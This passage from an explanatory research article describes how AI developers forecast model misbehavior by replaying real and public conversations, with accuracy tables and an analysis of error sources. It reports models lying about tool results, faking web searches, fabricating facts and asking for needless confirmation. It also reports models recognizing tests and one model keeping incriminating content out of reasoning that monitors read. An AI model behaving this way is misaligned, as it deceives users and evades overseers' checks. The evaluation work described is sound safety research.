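3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often it flags the new responses. This rate is the forecast.
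5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked three questions and the evaluator draws the third. The candidate receives all three questions and the old model's first two answers, then writes its own third answer. The prefix is partly off-policy, but every token the grader scores is on-policy. If the evaluator draws the first question instead, the prefix contains no earlier answers.

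In the notation of the first section, f(h) is the chance that the candidate misbehaves right after prefix h. Regenerating the response measures f directly, as long as the simulated product behaves like the real one. The weights on the prefixes may still be wrong, because they come from the old model's conversations and so are S(h), while the forecast should use M(h).

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models (the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 cover disallowed or harmful content and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The data excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

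The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so these forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

The same graders score the forecast and the outcome, so a match between the two doesn't show that either rate is correct.

### How accurate the forecasts were

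These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

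OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). Much of this correlation comes from differences between categories that hold in every model, such as fabricated facts being far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4, the published rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates, which involve no simulation.

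Predicting changes is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI evaluation built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed any of that evaluation's prompts. Excluding extremism would narrow the simulation's lead to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

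The main preregistered hypothesis failed. It stated that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The researchers scored each forecast by its average negative log-likelihood:

loss = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of flagged responses among N. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.66.

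This loss gives much more weight to common behaviors. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the forecast for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, yet the error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much loss. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. Without lying about tools, the old rates would have won by a wider margin. Because the result depends so heavily on these two categories, the test is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

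The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer can't use this split to choose between the two methods before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change that much.

The third step, searching for new misbehavior, also had some success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found it before release. They know of no other new form of misalignment in this traffic, so the search has been tested on only one case, a fairly common behavior.

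For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new behaviors in their search of real conversations. In about 700,000 conversations, a behavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their search would find any behavior that appeared at least ten times. If so, any new behavior was probably rarer than 0.003%.

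### What the predecessor's prefixes cost

A forecast can be wrong because the prefixes came from another model's conversations or because the simulated product differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, which became available after release.

| Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and on its own | Prefixes |
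| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own prefixes, and in production | Environment |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and in production | Both |

The two errors multiply:

production / forecast = (own-prefix simulation / forecast) × (production / own-prefix simulation)

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation on the model's own prefixes gives 20, and the production rate is 12. Using replayed prefixes made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, but the simulated environment raised the rate by a factor of 1.67. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast off by only a factor of 1.2, so a forecast can be close to the production rate even when both errors are larger.

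In the real data, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the production system. They have since fixed it.

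This is the most direct measurement available of how much foreign prefixes distort results in a real deployment, and the distortion was modest. The theoretical bounds from the second section are too loose to show this. But the factor of 2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the earlier answers, because GPT-5.2's conversations also came from different weeks, when people may have asked about different things. The two effects could add up or cancel.

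Some of the factor of 2.5 could also be due to chance. If a behavior occurs 5 times per 100,000 conversations and each rate is estimated from 200,000 conversations, each estimate is based on about ten occurrences. Two such counts can differ by a factor of 2.4 from sampling noise alone.

Using more recent prefixes may reduce the error. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt during deployment may explain some of this variation, but Williams and colleagues suggest that the latest traffic would probably have worked better than the long window they used.

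Later OpenAI reports focus on the environment. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The disallowed-content errors were mostly consistent with noise, but several of the misaligned-behavior errors were too large to be noise.

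To forecast changes, OpenAI now simulates both models on the same prefixes and compares the results, instead of comparing a simulation with production data. If the simulation halves both models' rates, true rates of 20 and 30 become 10 and 15, and the 50% increase is still correct. The bias cancels only if it changes both rates by the same factor. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then.

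### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a response, and their results depend on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' output. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

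The simulating model had four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and was asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A result near 50% can also mean that the judge is weak, although the researchers had tried to strengthen the judge while they improved the simulator. In later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated session 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates may be lower because the judge improved, or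 because the newer models took actions for which the original session was less help to the simulator.

For a forecast, matching the real rates of misalignment matters more than fooling a judge. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misalignment were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored internal use.

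Developers can also take the prefixes from a model closer to the candidate. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI drew each sample of coding sessions from a mixture of GPT-5.4 and a nearly final version of GPT-5.5 that its staff were already using.

### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

Real conversations should look less like tests than invented ones. Williams and colleagues checked this with three measurements on transcripts from GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as real use or an evaluation. Monitors searched the reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", the researchers' term for any reasoning about how its work would be overseen or graded.

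| Source of the transcript | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious cues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or users trying out the model.

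The simulated conversations in this comparison used GPT-5.2's own prefixes. They show that GPT-5.2 didn't recognize the environment as simulated, but not whether a new model would notice its predecessor's answers in the context. An evaluator could test that by running the new model on its own prefixes and on its predecessor's, then comparing how often its reasoning mentions being tested.

Replays of agents have been less convincing. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions used a mixture of models, so the increase could be due to the simulation or to the newer models showing such awareness more often in general.

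The difference matters because the replay suggested a large safety improvement. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, the drop was about 57%, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. But the graders judged misalignment by reading the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehavior that the graders missed.

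### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside an AI company can't use its private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to regenerate the last response in 100,000 of these conversations.

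The average error with WildChat replays was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is useful for a rough ranking, but too low for a decision that depends on one category.

The result seems to suggest that even prefixes from much older models do little harm. But most WildChat conversations are very short. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, about 67% had at most two user messages, so the prefix contained at most one earlier answer. WildChat therefore mainly tests the effect of old questions from different users, and only weakly tests the effect of text from another model.

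Sheahan and Carroll examined five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking. The post reports errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. It also gives an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agent-related ones, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Short chats from 2023 rarely involve tools, so we would expect poor forecasts of tool use.

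Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. Most of the increase came from concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, probably because a grader needs the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

### What a replay leaves out

The candidate writes only one response per conversation, so the replay can't measure errors that accumulate over many turns or how users would react to the candidate's earlier answers. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement.

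GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also came from the same company within a few months of each other, so their answers probably led to similar conversations. The factor of 2.5 may not hold if a developer switches to another company's model or gives its model a new tool. For example, people will ask a model with access to their email for things that never appear in older conversations.

Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Evaluators still need adversarial tests and scripted histories for such failures.

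Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often, then weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose 1% of conversations involve security work, and the evaluator makes them 10% of the sample. Each one then counts as 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1 conversations, and each of the others counts as 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. These weights are more stable than the importance weights described earlier because the evaluator chooses them. They help only if the evaluator can identify risky conversations in advance.

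### What an outside evaluator can copy

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use nearly all of this method, because it has its own conversation records. Before switching models, it should replay the current model on those conversations and compare the graded rates with those of the original responses. If the rates differ greatly, the replay environment is faulty, and the company should fix it before testing the new model. After the switch, it can replay the new model on both old and new conversations to measure the prefix error for its own users.

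An auditor without private records can replay public conversations through several models and grade them all the same way. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, the simulated-audit tool described in the previous section, and the two methods' rankings of them had a correlation of 0.97. Petri tests for serious misbehavior in invented scenarios rather than replaying public conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll suspect both methods may partly measure general quality. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which might favor other OpenAI models.

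The auditor should report comparisons between models rather than deployment rates, since there is no production data to check the rates against. The sample size determines which differences the auditor can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 100 to 150 cases per 100,000, the auditor needs about 78,000 responses from each model. A rise from 10 to 15 requires about 780,000 from each, which is most of WildChat.
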